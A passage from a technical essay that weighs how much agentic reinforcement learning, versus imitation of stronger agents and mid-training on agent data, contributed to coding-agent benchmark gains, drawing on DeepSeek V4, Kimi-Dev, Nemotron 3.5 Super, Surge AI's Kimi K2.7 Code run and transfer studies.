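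The first result is evidence that RL can add something to imitation. The model had already learned from specialists trained with agentic RL, and further RL still helped. The second suggests that agentic RL carries over less widely than one might hope, since practice in repositories and on the web didn't make the model better at using unfamiliar tools. This is a little surprising given that o1 did well on METR's agent tasks with no disclosed training on tools. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, and they and o1's coding problems may be more like each other than either is like a customer-service call.

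V3.2-Exp is a poor control. It came from an earlier training run that also included RL on reasoning and on human preferences, so the two models differ in more than their environments. A cleaner experiment would have trained copies of one checkpoint with the same amount of RL on different tasks. The ablation also used a partly trained checkpoint. A model that hasn't been through its final RL stage has more room to improve, and the same synthetic tasks might add less once it has trained on everything else. The ablation therefore doesn't measure how much synthetic tasks contributed to V3.2's final score.

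DeepSeek says that its RL did not use the tests' environments or tools, but the synthetic tasks still resemble the tests in form. Both require a model to call functions until it reaches a result that software can check.

The tasks also seem to have been about the right difficulty. V3.2-Exp, which wrote them, solved 12% of a sample of 50 on its first attempt and 26% within four attempts, while GPT-5 solved 62% on its first. A model can apparently write tasks that it usually fails, because it writes each task and its checker together and only later has to find the answer through the tools. For these tasks, DeepSeek therefore didn't need a stronger model to teach its agents, only a reliable way to check the results.

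Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, nearly matched V3.2 on SWE-bench Verified (71.3% against 73.1%) and slightly beat it on AIME 2025, but it scored 20.4% on MCP-Mark, against V3.2's 38.0%. This is consistent with the idea that broad tool use needs its own training, but the comparison is rough because the two models had different base models and DeepSeek ran the MCP-Mark tests in its own environment. The next generation offers no similar contrast, because DeepSeek describes V4-Pro as about level on public agent benchmarks with two open models from 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1.

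### V4: a new base and no final round of RL

DeepSeek changed far more for V4 than it had for V3.2. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a preview release of two models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both have a new attention design and a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash on 32 trillion, each more than twice as many as V3. If compute is roughly estimated as active parameters times tokens, V4-Pro's pretraining took about three times as much as V3's, and V4-Flash's about three quarters as much.

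DeepSeek tested the base models before any post-training, which isolates the effect of everything up to that point:

| Test | V3.2 base | V4-Flash base | V4-Pro base |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 28.3% | 30.1% | 55.2% |
| FACTS Parametric (recall of facts) | 27.1% | 33.9% | 62.6% |
| LongBench-V2 (long documents) | 40.2% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| MATH | 60.5% | 57.4% | 64.5% |
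| HumanEval (short programs) | 62.8% | 69.5% | 76.8% |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 63.9% | 56.8% | 59.2% |

The largest gains are in factual knowledge. DeepSeek had attributed V3.2's weakness in this area to too little training compute and planned to correct it with more pretraining. It credits V4-Flash's lead over the larger V3.2 base to better architecture, data and training methods. Results in mathematics and code are mixed, and both new models score lower than V3.2 on BigCodeBench. These tests use short problems, so they are weak evidence of how well each base would support an agent.

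Two of V4's changes before post-training could directly help it as an agent. DeepSeek added agentic data to mid-training, with the stated aim of improving coding, so in a comparison of the model before and after RL, some of its agent skill would count as pretraining. DeepSeek also extended the context window to a million tokens, about eight times V3.2's. V3.2 often ran out of context on search tasks, so the larger window could raise V4's agent scores even if its agent training were no better.

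Post-training again began with specialist models. For each domain, such as mathematics, coding or agent work, DeepSeek fine-tuned a copy of the base model and then applied GRPO. It also trained specialists for different amounts of reasoning by varying the length penalty and the context window. For tasks that software can't check, the model judged attempts against written criteria, and DeepSeek also used RL to train its judging. DeepSeek says this gives robust scoring with few human labels, which would let it use RL on such tasks.

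DeepSeek then replaced V3.2's final round of mixed RL with on-policy distillation. The blog post *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) puts the number of specialists at more than ten. The final model, or student, makes its own attempts, and training moves its probabilities towards those of a specialist. If p is the student's probability for each possible next token and q is the specialist's, the quantity to reduce is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

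D = Σ p log(p / q)

Suppose the student has just edited a file and must choose between running the tests and submitting its work, with each choice simplified to a single token. The student gives each choice a probability of 0.5, while the specialist would run the tests with probability 0.9. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. If training raises the student's probability of running the tests to 0.8, D falls to 0.04. Each choice gets its own correction, unlike in simple GRPO. Because the student trains on its own attempts, it also learns what the specialist would do after the student's mistakes, whereas Ross's racing network had no such examples to learn from.

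This makes it harder to say whether V4 depended on agentic RL. In the last stage, DeepSeek replaced RL with training that rewards the final model for resembling a specialist, not for completing the task. But the agent specialist went through RL before it served as a teacher, so V4 is not evidence that a laboratory can do without agentic RL.

DeepSeek credits V4's results on reasoning tests to longer reasoning. Its summary of the agent results compares the finished models with rivals but doesn't credit the scores to any one training stage. In the company's internal tests, V4-Pro does better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and comes close to Claude Opus 4.5. The base model, context window, agent data and final training stage all changed between V3.2 and V4, so it's impossible to tell from V4's lead how much each contributed.

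The comparison between V4-Pro and V4-Flash is more informative, because DeepSeek used the same post-training pipeline for both. With a larger reasoning budget, V4-Flash performs about as well as V4-Pro on reasoning tasks. It also matches V4-Pro on several agent benchmarks but falls behind on the hardest ones. Longer reasoning and the same kind of agent training did not fully make up for a smaller base model on hard agent tasks, although V4-Flash may also have had weaker specialist models to learn from.

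## Kimi-Dev: a coding agent made without agentic RL

DeepSeek used agentic RL for both V3.2 and V4, so Moonshot AI's Kimi-Dev, an open 72-billion-parameter model, is a better test of how good a coding agent can get without agentic RL. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained the model to fix bugs in separate single-turn steps, then taught it by imitation to act freely in a repository.

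Yang and colleagues had practical reasons to avoid agentic RL. A software agent usually learns whether it succeeded only at the end of a long attempt, and earlier RL training of such agents had often become unstable or collapsed when attempts ran past a few dozen steps. They argued that a model could learn the component skills, such as finding the faulty file and writing the fix, from single-turn training, and would then need only light training to combine them as an agent.

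### A fixed workflow in place of an agent

In the Agentless workflow, a program decides the order of the steps and the model answers one prompt at a time. The first prompt contains the bug report and a list of the repository's files, and the model names up to five files to change. The second contains the full text of those files, and the model writes its edits. It can't open another file or run the code. Kimi-Dev also writes tests in the same two steps. A good test fails on the faulty code and passes once the bug is fixed.

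Training started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B base model and had three stages:

- **Mid-training** on about 150 billion tokens, mostly drawn from GitHub pull requests (code changes that developers propose to a project) and synthetic data
- **SFT** on DeepSeek R1's reasoning as it located files and wrote patches and tests
- **RL** on the editing step alone, because the model was already good at finding files

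In the RL stage, the model made ten attempts at each of 1,024 problems. A patch earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the real tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers initially dropped problems that the model had failed 16 times out of 16, then brought some back as it improved. The model never saw a test result before it finished writing, so this training is level 1 on the scale of agency.

With one patch and one test per bug, Kimi-Dev solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified. With 40 of each it solved 60.4%, the best result at the time for a workflow of this kind. The program discards tests that don't fail on the original code, runs every patch against every remaining test file, and picks the patch with the highest score:

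S = (failing tests that now pass) / (all failing tests) + (passing tests that still pass) / (all passing tests)

Suppose the test files contain 10 failing tests and 50 passing ones. A patch that fixes 8 of the failures and breaks nothing scores 0.8 + 1 = 1.8. A patch that fixes all 10 but breaks 15 of the passing tests scores 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, so the program submits the first patch. The extra 12.4 points come from inference compute and running code, with no change to the weights. The 48.0% figure is fairer to compare with agents that get one attempt.

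### Turning the workflow model into an agent

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on 5,016 public SWE-smith trajectories, which are records of agents repairing artificially created bugs. They tested the fine-tuned model in SWE-agent, a harness that lets a model run commands, edit files and return to earlier steps at any point. The model solved 48.6% of SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt, about the same as the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

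That score is only slightly better than the 48.0% it scored in the workflow. Acting freely helped more when the model had repeated attempts. As an agent, it solved 74.0% of the problems within ten attempts, while the workflow needed 30 to reach 73.8%.

A bug in SymPy, a mathematics library, shows why. Symbol objects had gained an attribute they shouldn't have, because one of their parent classes lacked a declaration. In 40 attempts, the workflow never picked the right file. Agents could write a short script to reproduce the bug and rerun it after each edit, so they at least learned that their first fix had failed. Only the agent built on the full Kimi-Dev model then listed every parent class and found the one responsible.

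To see which training stage helped, the researchers fine-tuned four versions of the model on the same trajectories: the base model, the mid-trained model, the model after reasoning SFT, and the final model after RL. The final model needed only 100 trajectories to match the base model's score with all 5,016, but the mid-trained model roughly matched the later versions after 200. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of mid-training for coding agents, reports that with the full set the base model scores 38.0% and the mid-trained model about 46%, the latter estimated from Yang and colleagues' chart. If those figures are right, mid-training accounts for about 8 of the 10.6 points between the base model and Kimi-Dev. Reasoning SFT and RL together account for the rest, so even single-turn RL contributed fairly little to the final score.

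Without fine-tuning on trajectories, the RL version did worse in the agent harness than the version from before RL. Yang and colleagues suggest that RL may have overfitted the model to the workflow's input and output format. A little fine-tuning removed the problem, so it seems to have come more from format than from lost ability.

The researchers also used another Moonshot model to mark the point in each attempt where the agent finished its first fix. Over three runs of the 500 problems, the agent built on the base model had a correct fix at that point 484 times, and had 94 more successes by the end. For the agent built on the RL version, the figures were 605 and 113. So 121 of the RL agent's 140 extra successes came from a better first fix. Recovery also improved, but less, from about 9% of the attempts that were still wrong to about 13%. The researchers call this measurement coarse, because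 the later steps include writing tests as well as revising the fix. The result contrasts with Zhu and colleagues' small models, in which agentic RL mostly improved recovery from mistakes. Single-turn training may be better for learning to write patches than for learning what to do when a patch fails.

The advantage was also less durable on SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent bugs, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. On both, the later versions led with few trajectories, but the base and mid-trained models narrowed the gap with more.

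### Which models taught Kimi-Dev to act

Kimi-Dev was trained without agentic RL, but simulated agent sessions made up more than a quarter of its mid-training data. The researchers used about 10 billion tokens of these sessions four times, which accounts for roughly 40 billion of the 150 billion mid-training tokens.

The model in those sessions was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the chat version of Kimi-Dev's own base model. It could open and search files but couldn't run anything. The researchers kept sessions in which it found at least one of the right files, then scripted the rest of each one. They added a step in which the agent opens a wrong file, with a remark that the file doesn't need changing. Then they rewrote the human developer's commits as the agent's actions, using each commit message as its reasoning. Training on these sessions is imitation without a stronger model as the teacher, since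 the searches came from a model of about the same ability, checked against a known answer, and the fixes came from a person.

R1 supplied the reasoning for Kimi-Dev's SFT stage, and DeepSeek describes R1's training on code as single-turn. Up to this point, nothing in Kimi-Dev's history clearly depends on agentic RL.

The SWE-smith trajectories, however, came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yang and colleagues don't discuss how Anthropic trained the model. It scored 62.3% in the same harness, 13 points above the October version of 3.5 Sonnet. Agentic RL in repositories could plausibly explain the gain, but as with o1, the score alone can't prove it. If Anthropic did use agentic RL, then Kimi-Dev's developers used data from a model trained that way, even though they didn't run agentic RL themselves.

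Changing the trajectories makes a very large difference, which is evidence against the idea that the model already had the repair skill and learned little more from them than the harness's format and a sensible order of work. That idea would make the teacher's training less important, and it could explain how 100 trajectories might be enough to match the base model's best score.

### Better trajectories erase Kimi-Dev's lead

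The *daVinci-Dev* team ran Zhipu AI's GLM-4.6 on tasks from real repositories, up to four times each, and kept about 18,500 attempts that passed the tests. They then fine-tuned several models on either these trajectories or the SWE-smith set. All the scores are for SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness:

| Starting model | After SFT on SWE-smith trajectories | After SFT on GLM-4.6 trajectories |
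|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B base | 38.0% | 56.6% |
| Kimi-Dev | 48.6% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B after mid-training on pull requests | 46.4% | 58.2% |

With the newer trajectories, the plain base model gains 18.6 points and Kimi-Dev's lead disappears. The agent that scored 56.6% learned entirely by imitating GLM-4.6, without special mid-training or RL of any kind.

The experiment doesn't isolate the teacher's quality, because the GLM-4.6 set also has about six times as many tokens, takes its tasks from real pull requests rather than artificial bugs, and contains only successful attempts. But it does show that Kimi-Dev's long single-turn training and a better set of demonstrations can largely replace each other on this benchmark. The result also makes Kimi-Dev weaker evidence that agent skill can come from non-agentic training, because the simplest way to get a better score was to copy a better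 agent. *daVinci-Dev* doesn't describe how GLM-4.6 was trained, so the role of agentic RL in producing the teacher remains uncertain here too.

Comparisons among smaller models also favour imitation. SWE-smith fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on trajectories and reached 40.2%. On the newer Qwen3-32B, two later imitation-trained agents reached 52.6% and 54.6%, while an agent that Michael Luo and colleagues trained with RL alone reached 42.2%. The harnesses and budgets differ, and these results don't establish 42.2% as the limit of agentic RL. Still, imitation seems to have been the better choice for a team with modest resources and access to a strong model's trajectories.

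### Agent data in mid-training

Kimi-Dev mixed simulated agent sessions with ordinary software data, so we can't tell from its results which of them helped. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this directly in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026). They mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, once with agent trajectories as about a tenth of the data and once with none. The other data included whole repositories, pull requests, commit histories and build logs. They then gave both versions, and a third with no mid-training, the same SFT on agent trajectories.

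| Mid-training | SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands harness | SWE-bench Verified, average of six harnesses | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 48.1% | 22.9% |
| Without agent trajectories | 60.5% | 49.9% | 18.5% |
| With agent trajectories | 63.5% | 59.8% | 25.1% |

Software data alone made almost no difference on SWE-bench Verified. The trajectories added 3 points in OpenHands, an open harness for software agents, and nearly 10 points on average across six harnesses. Much of what the model learned from them was apparently how to use unfamiliar tools, which a test in a single harness would mostly miss. Each result comes from one training run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one or two points may be noise, but the average gain across the six harnesses is too large to be noise.

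Good demonstrations of agent work probably make up for most of what a model would have learned from static code, at least on this benchmark. In *daVinci-Dev*, mid-training on pull requests, with no recorded agent sessions, raised the score by 8.4 points with the weaker SWE-smith trajectories but only 1.6 points with the GLM-4.6 trajectories. NVIDIA's SFT was heavier still, at about 430,000 trajectories, and software data added 0.8 points.

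NVIDIA's researchers also found that training the model to predict the tools' output as well as the agent's own actions lowered its score on SWE-bench Verified from 37.8% to 27.5%, in a test with an earlier version of their SFT data. Yang and colleagues had trained Kimi-Dev on both, hoping it would learn how an environment responds. Kimi-Dev's simulated tools only displayed, searched and edited files, so the harm may have been smaller, but the result suggests that its training recipe could have been better.

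As with DeepSeek's V4, comparing a model before and after RL can miss a lot of the agent skill it learned from agent data in mid-training. The 72-billion-parameter model in *daVinci-Dev* solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified after mid-training on pull requests and GLM-4.6's sessions, before any SFT or RL.

### How far imitation has reached

Singhal and colleagues took the method furthest with Nemotron 3.5 Super, which has 120 billion parameters and uses 12 billion for each token. It scored 74.3% on SWE-bench Verified after 280 billion tokens of mid-training and then SFT, with no RL at either stage. GPT-5 scored 74.9% and DeepSeek's V3.2 73.1%, though in different harnesses. So on this benchmark, imitation was enough to roughly match OpenAI's best model of August 2025 about a year later. Most of the SFT trajectories came from GLM-5.2, which had probably been through agent training itself, since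 its maker describes the GLM-5 series as a move to "agentic engineering".

The same model scored only 15.7% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer tasks that its creators wrote from scratch. Mid-training helped, since the model scored 11.7% without it. But a model can evidently match GPT-5 at repairing known bugs and still fail most longer tasks. The study gives no DeepSWE scores for the best frontier agents, so it doesn't show how far behind them the model was.

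NVIDIA's released version of Nemotron 3.5 Super went through RL, followed by distillation from specialist models, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that it scored 24.6% on DeepSWE. The closest version without RL, which had the same 65 billion tokens of mid-training, scored 13.5%. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, the two scored about the same, at 51.8% with RL and 52.4% without. The released model also had different SFT data, which could account for some or all of its 11-point lead on DeepSWE, so these results aren't enough to conclude that RL helps mainly on long tasks. NVIDIA raised the released model's DeepSWE score by another 10 points, to 34.5%, just by running several agents in parallel and having the model check the results.

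A cleaner test would apply agentic RL to the imitation-trained model and change nothing else. Singhal and colleagues tried a short run of 20 GRPO steps on the smaller model, using a mixture of tasks, and its SWE-bench score hardly moved. They say that 20 steps is too few to measure a gain, that clear gains on top of strong SFT were hard to get with the small model, and that RL on the large one needed too much compute. They also kept SFT fairly short so that RL could add more. Earlier experiments by Bansal and colleagues had suggested the same trade-off.

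One founder reported that laboratories behind the frontier prefer SFT, and the cost of RL helps explain why. Barber and Denain add that SFT is more practical when good trajectories are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not. An interviewee told them its use was growing, especially for training models to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. Good trajectories are easiest to produce when someone else already has a better agent. Kimi-Dev was fine-tuned on trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but still scored 14 points lower than that model.

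A laboratory with the best agent has no stronger one to copy. It can fine-tune on its own agent's successful attempts, pay people to demonstrate the work, or rewrite human records, as Yang and colleagues did with commits. These methods might improve an agent a lot, but none of the agents described here reached the frontier that way, and Moonshot AI later used agentic RL to train a stronger coding model, Kimi K2.7 Code.

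## Kimi K2.7 Code: what one agentic RL run added

Singhal and colleagues' RL run was too short to measure a gain. Surge AI, which sells training data and tasks to AI laboratories, carried out a longer run on a much stronger model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, an open coding agent with a trillion parameters. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained the model by RL alone on 1,700 tasks and compared its scores on six benchmarks before and after. The RL is nearly the only difference between the two versions, so the comparison is a fairly direct measurement of what one more round of agentic RL adds to a good agent.

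### Training on 1,700 tasks

Experts wrote the tasks for Surge AI. In 1,000 of them, the agent changes a real code repository to meet a list of specific requirements, including some about what must stay the same. In the other 700, it has to produce something in a command-line environment, and hidden checks inspect the result. All 1,700 tasks are at level 4 on the scale of agency. Mehta and colleagues compared the tasks with the six benchmarks and found no overlap.

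They left the model's original weights alone and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a full matrix of weights. For a matrix of 7,000 by 7,000, or 49 million weights, an adapter of rank 32 has 2 × 32 × 7,000 = 448,000 weights, less than 1% as many. The run went through the tasks about once, with eight attempts at each, or nearly 14,000 attempts in all. The algorithm was a variant of GRPO that computes advantages the same way.

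The reward for an attempt is the share of requested checks that it passes, unless it breaks something that used to work:

R = (requested checks passed / all requested checks) × (1 if every test of existing behaviour still passes, otherwise 0)

An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns a reward of 0.25, but failing a single test of existing behaviour reduces the reward to zero, even if all 12 checks pass. The terminal tasks have no tests of existing behaviour, so their reward depends only on the share of requested checks passed.

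Partial credit matters because it leaves fewer of the uninformative groups in which every attempt gets the same reward. Under a pass/fail reward, if each of G attempts succeeds with probability q, the chance of such a group is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail 43% of the time. At 5%, they will all fail 66% of the time, so the hardest tasks waste the most computation.

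Suppose all eight attempts at a task with 12 checks fail. Four pass nine checks, two pass six, and two break existing behaviour, so their rewards are 0.75, 0.5 and 0 respectively, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.306. The advantages are then +0.82, 0 and −1.63, and the update reinforces the most complete attempts even though none succeeded. Partial credit therefore relaxes the need for a minimum pass rate, although the model must still get part of the task right. Mehta and colleagues didn't repeat the run with a pass/fail reward, so nobody knows how much partial credit helped in practice.

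### Gains on all six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
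| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

SWE-Marathon tasks require building complete systems, such as a clone of an existing product, and experts estimate that some would take a person up to 400 hours. The 20-point gain represents only four more tasks, since the trained model solved five and the original solved one.

Three of the six intervals include zero, but the pooled average gain is 7 points, with an interval from 3 to 11. The average includes Terminal-Bench 4 but not Terminal-Bench 3, because version 4 is a revision of version 3. The model also improved in both harnesses that it had never used in training, on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-Marathon, so not everything it learned was specific to one harness.

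The starting scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. Surge AI's own run of the original model on DeepSWE scored 26.5%, 4.5 points below the public score. Mehta and colleagues used the public score, which makes their gain look smaller, but a 4.5-point difference between two tests of the same weights is large compared with a gain of 12.4 points. They didn't run the original model on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so part of the gain there could come from differences in how the two organisations ran the test. The pooled result remains significant without these two benchmarks, though less strongly (p = 0.02).

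The pattern resembles NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3.5 Super, where the version with RL led on DeepSWE but not on SWE-Bench Pro. Surge AI's comparison isolates the effect of RL better because its two versions started from identical weights. Both results suggest that agentic RL helps more with long, unfamiliar tasks than with ordinary bug fixes, although the intervals for Surge AI's two gains overlap heavily.

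The trained model also took fewer steps, with its median attempt falling from 150 to 98 on DeepSWE and from 102 to 78 on Terminal-Bench 3. By contrast, most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain in mathematics came with much longer reasoning. However, Mehta and colleagues report steps rather than tokens, and a single step can contain a lot of reasoning.

### Most failures were near-misses

In Surge AI's own run, the original model failed 83 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks. The median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested change, and 84% of the failed attempts broke nothing that had worked before. So the original model could already do most of what the tasks required.

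A small improvement in thoroughness can raise a score a lot when a task counts only if every requirement is met. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, it completes the task 36% of the time. At 98% per requirement, it completes the task 67% of the time.

Mehta and colleagues read pairs of attempts in which the original model failed and the trained model passed. One task had 20 requirements, and the eighteenth asked for two methods on a specific object. The original model wrote them as stand-alone functions and failed 16 of 137 tests. The trained model put them on the object and passed all 137. In another task, default values had to work in both named and anonymous functions. The original model handled only anonymous functions and tested only those, so its tests could not reveal the omission. The trained model began by testing the specification's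 example of a named function.

The trained model was also better at finding something to check its work against. On a SWE-Marathon task, it had to write a program to decompress files but had no tool to produce test files. It wrote a compressor first, then confirmed that its decompressor recovered the original files.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that RL taught the model a way of finishing work rather than new knowledge. This is plausible, since the training tasks included no compressors. But they looked mainly at tasks that the trained model newly solved, so the pairs were bound to show improvement and don't show whether the same habits caused failures elsewhere. They also ran each benchmark only once per model. The original model solved none of the Terminal-Bench 4 tasks in that run, but might have solved some with ten attempts. So the experiment doesn't show whether RL gave the model new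 abilities or made it more reliable at work it could sometimes do already.

### What the experiment leaves out

Kimi K2.7 Code was already a trained agent before Surge AI's run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.7 Code* describes a model built for long coding tasks, which scored 62.0 on the company's own coding benchmark, compared with 50.9 for its predecessor, K2.6, and 69.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Surge AI's run shows what additional agentic RL did for such a model, but not how much of the model's original ability came from agentic RL. The same 1,700 tasks might have added more or less to a model with no agent training.

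The gains also come from a single training run, and a second run with a different random seed might have produced different gains. The intervals in the table account for chance in the tests but not in the training.

Mehta and colleagues didn't compare agentic RL with imitation, which is the most important omission for the question of dependence. They could have fine-tuned another copy of the model on its own successful attempts at the same tasks. Without that comparison, their result shows that agentic RL was sufficient for the gain but not that it was necessary. They also didn't train on cheaper, automatically generated tasks, so the result doesn't show that expert-written ones are worth the cost. They have a commercial interest in both conclusions. In their favour, they chose the final checkpoint in advance, tuned no settings on the benchmarks, and say they tested the model on no other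 benchmarks.

### Agentic RL from a weaker start

An earlier experiment did train the model to imitate its own successes. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the chat model that had searched the repositories in Kimi-Dev's simulated sessions, and used no stronger model as a teacher. The model attempted each of 7,249 repository tasks ten times, and they fine-tuned it on the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests. They then applied agentic RL in two stages, doubling the context length and the maximum number of turns in the second.

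| Model | SWE-bench Verified, one attempt | SWE-bench Verified, within ten attempts | SWE-rebench, June problems, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.6% |
| After SFT on its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% | 21.0% |
| After the first RL stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 31.2% |
| After the second RL stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 31.7% |

RL accounts for 18.5 of the 27.6 points gained on SWE-bench Verified, or about two thirds. The comparison with imitation somewhat favours RL, because the model imitated its own successes for only one round, whereas during RL it kept generating new attempts as it improved. More rounds of imitation might have closed part of the gap.

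The second stage's contribution is doubtful. Golubev and colleagues tested the final model with twice as much context as the earlier versions, so some of its extra 3.3 points may come from the longer context. On the June problems from SWE-rebench, a collection of recent bugs kept out of the training data, the score barely changed.

The ten-attempt scores help test whether agentic RL adds ability. After RL, the agent solved more problems in one attempt than the original model did in ten. The scores show no sign of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found with single-turn RL, although in their tests the original model sometimes overtook the RL-trained one only after more than ten attempts. The original model failed largely because it formatted commands badly, so some of the early improvement came from learning to use the tools.

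The final score of 39.0% was modest even in 2025, and the base version of the same Qwen model scored much higher after imitating GLM-4.6. But agentic RL roughly matched the score that the base version reached after training on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trajectories, without a better agent to copy.

### Twenty times more RL on one base

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, trained its first agent model, Composer 1, by RL in a range of software-development environments. According to its *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the company then scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model, using more compute for post-training than had gone into pretraining. On Cursor's internal benchmark of real coding problems, the new model soon overtook Composer 1 and kept improving as RL continued, with the largest gains on hard problems.

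This is useful evidence that agentic RL kept working beyond a small initial amount, but the comparison is less clean than Surge AI's. During RL, Composer 1.5 learned to reason briefly on easy problems and at length on hard ones, and to summarise its progress when it ran out of context so that it could continue. The summaries may account for some of Composer's gain on long tasks, since clearing the context alone raised DeepSeek V3.2's BrowseComp score by 16 points. Outsiders also can't rerun the benchmark.

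In *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also reports that its model improved steadily with more agentic RL steps. The company had greatly increased the number of environments and improved its data. The model learned to take more turns on hard SWE-Bench Pro problems, but Cognition's staff found that in everyday use it also overthought problems and checked its work too often. After training, Kimi K2.7 Code checked its work more carefully while taking fewer steps, so this kind of training doesn't always lead to extra turns.

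For Composer 2, which followed in March 2026, Cursor switched to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and pretrained it further on code-heavy data before applying RL. Cursor found that models that predicted the next token better after this stage also performed better after RL. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Composer 2.5 was trained the same way and ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. Composer 1.5 shows that a company can get a lot more from the same base with more RL, and Composer 2's training suggests that RL works better on a better base.

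### Transfer from one kind of agent work to another

Agentic RL would account for more of the recent progress if training on one kind of task also improved performance on others. Surge AI's Kimi experiment can't show whether it does, because the training tasks and the six benchmarks all involved coding and technical work in a terminal.

An earlier Surge AI study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, tested a wider gap between training tasks and benchmarks. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an open Qwen model with 122 billion parameters on 363 tasks involving spreadsheets, calendars, browsers and other office tools. None of these tasks involved software engineering. The model's score still rose from 20.5% to 26.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 42 more tasks, and from 44.9% to 47.7% on Terminal-Bench 2. The share of SWE-Bench Pro attempts in which it ran a formal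 test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, which fits the idea that it had learned general habits of checking its work.

The study doesn't show that RL caused this transfer, because the model first imitated 3,000 successful trajectories from Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 is a capable coding agent, and the model may have picked up its habits by imitating its office work. The imitation stage was included because the original model rarely completed the office tasks, even with four attempts. The study also reports only one training run and gives no uncertainty intervals.

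Training on one narrow environment can make an agent worse elsewhere. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in one of four simple environments at a time (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory), then tested it in the other three. One of their two starting models had already been trained to imitate examples from three of the four. RL raised that model's success rate by 20 to 61 points in the environment used for training, but all 12 of its scores in the other environments fell, by an average of about 4 points.

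These losses were partly avoidable. Liu, Guan and colleagues added irrelevant details to what the agent saw during training, such as the colour of a wall, so that it had to pick out what mattered. This raised the shop-trained model's household score from 17.0% to 25.8%, above the 21.9% it had before RL. Variety in training may therefore explain some of the difference between this study and Surge AI's, which used 27 categories of office task. Model size may also play a part, since Surge AI's model was about 15 times as large. DeepSeek's results fall between those of the two studies. Its RL on code and search did not improve performance on three tests of unfamiliar tools, but DeepSeek reported no general decline.

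### Transfer to mathematics and science questions

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that researchers still dispute how far the gains from RL on mathematics extend to other subjects. There is less evidence about whether agent training helps with mathematics or science, and the effects so far are small.

*Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B only on household tasks, then tested it on mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond's science questions. Imitating expert actions left the mathematics score about the same and lowered the science score from 51.5% to 44.6%. When ordinary agentic RL followed the imitation, both scores were roughly what they had been before any training, so RL seems to have reversed the loss in science without improving either score beyond its original level.

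A different kind of RL did raise the science score slightly, to 53.4%, about 2 points above the original model's. In this training, the model chose between an expert's next action and one of its own, then received its reward immediately, without seeing any result of the action. Under the boundary between levels 1 and 2, this is single-turn RL on material from agent tasks, so it isn't evidence that practice in an environment improves scientific reasoning.

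Mixing games into mathematics training had a larger average effect. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter base model either on mathematics alone or on the same mathematics plus the puzzle games Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. The model trained on mathematics alone averaged 49.3% across seven reasoning benchmarks. Adding the games with a reward for winning raised the average to 51.3%, and rewarding each move that a game-solving program judged good raised it to 52.8%.

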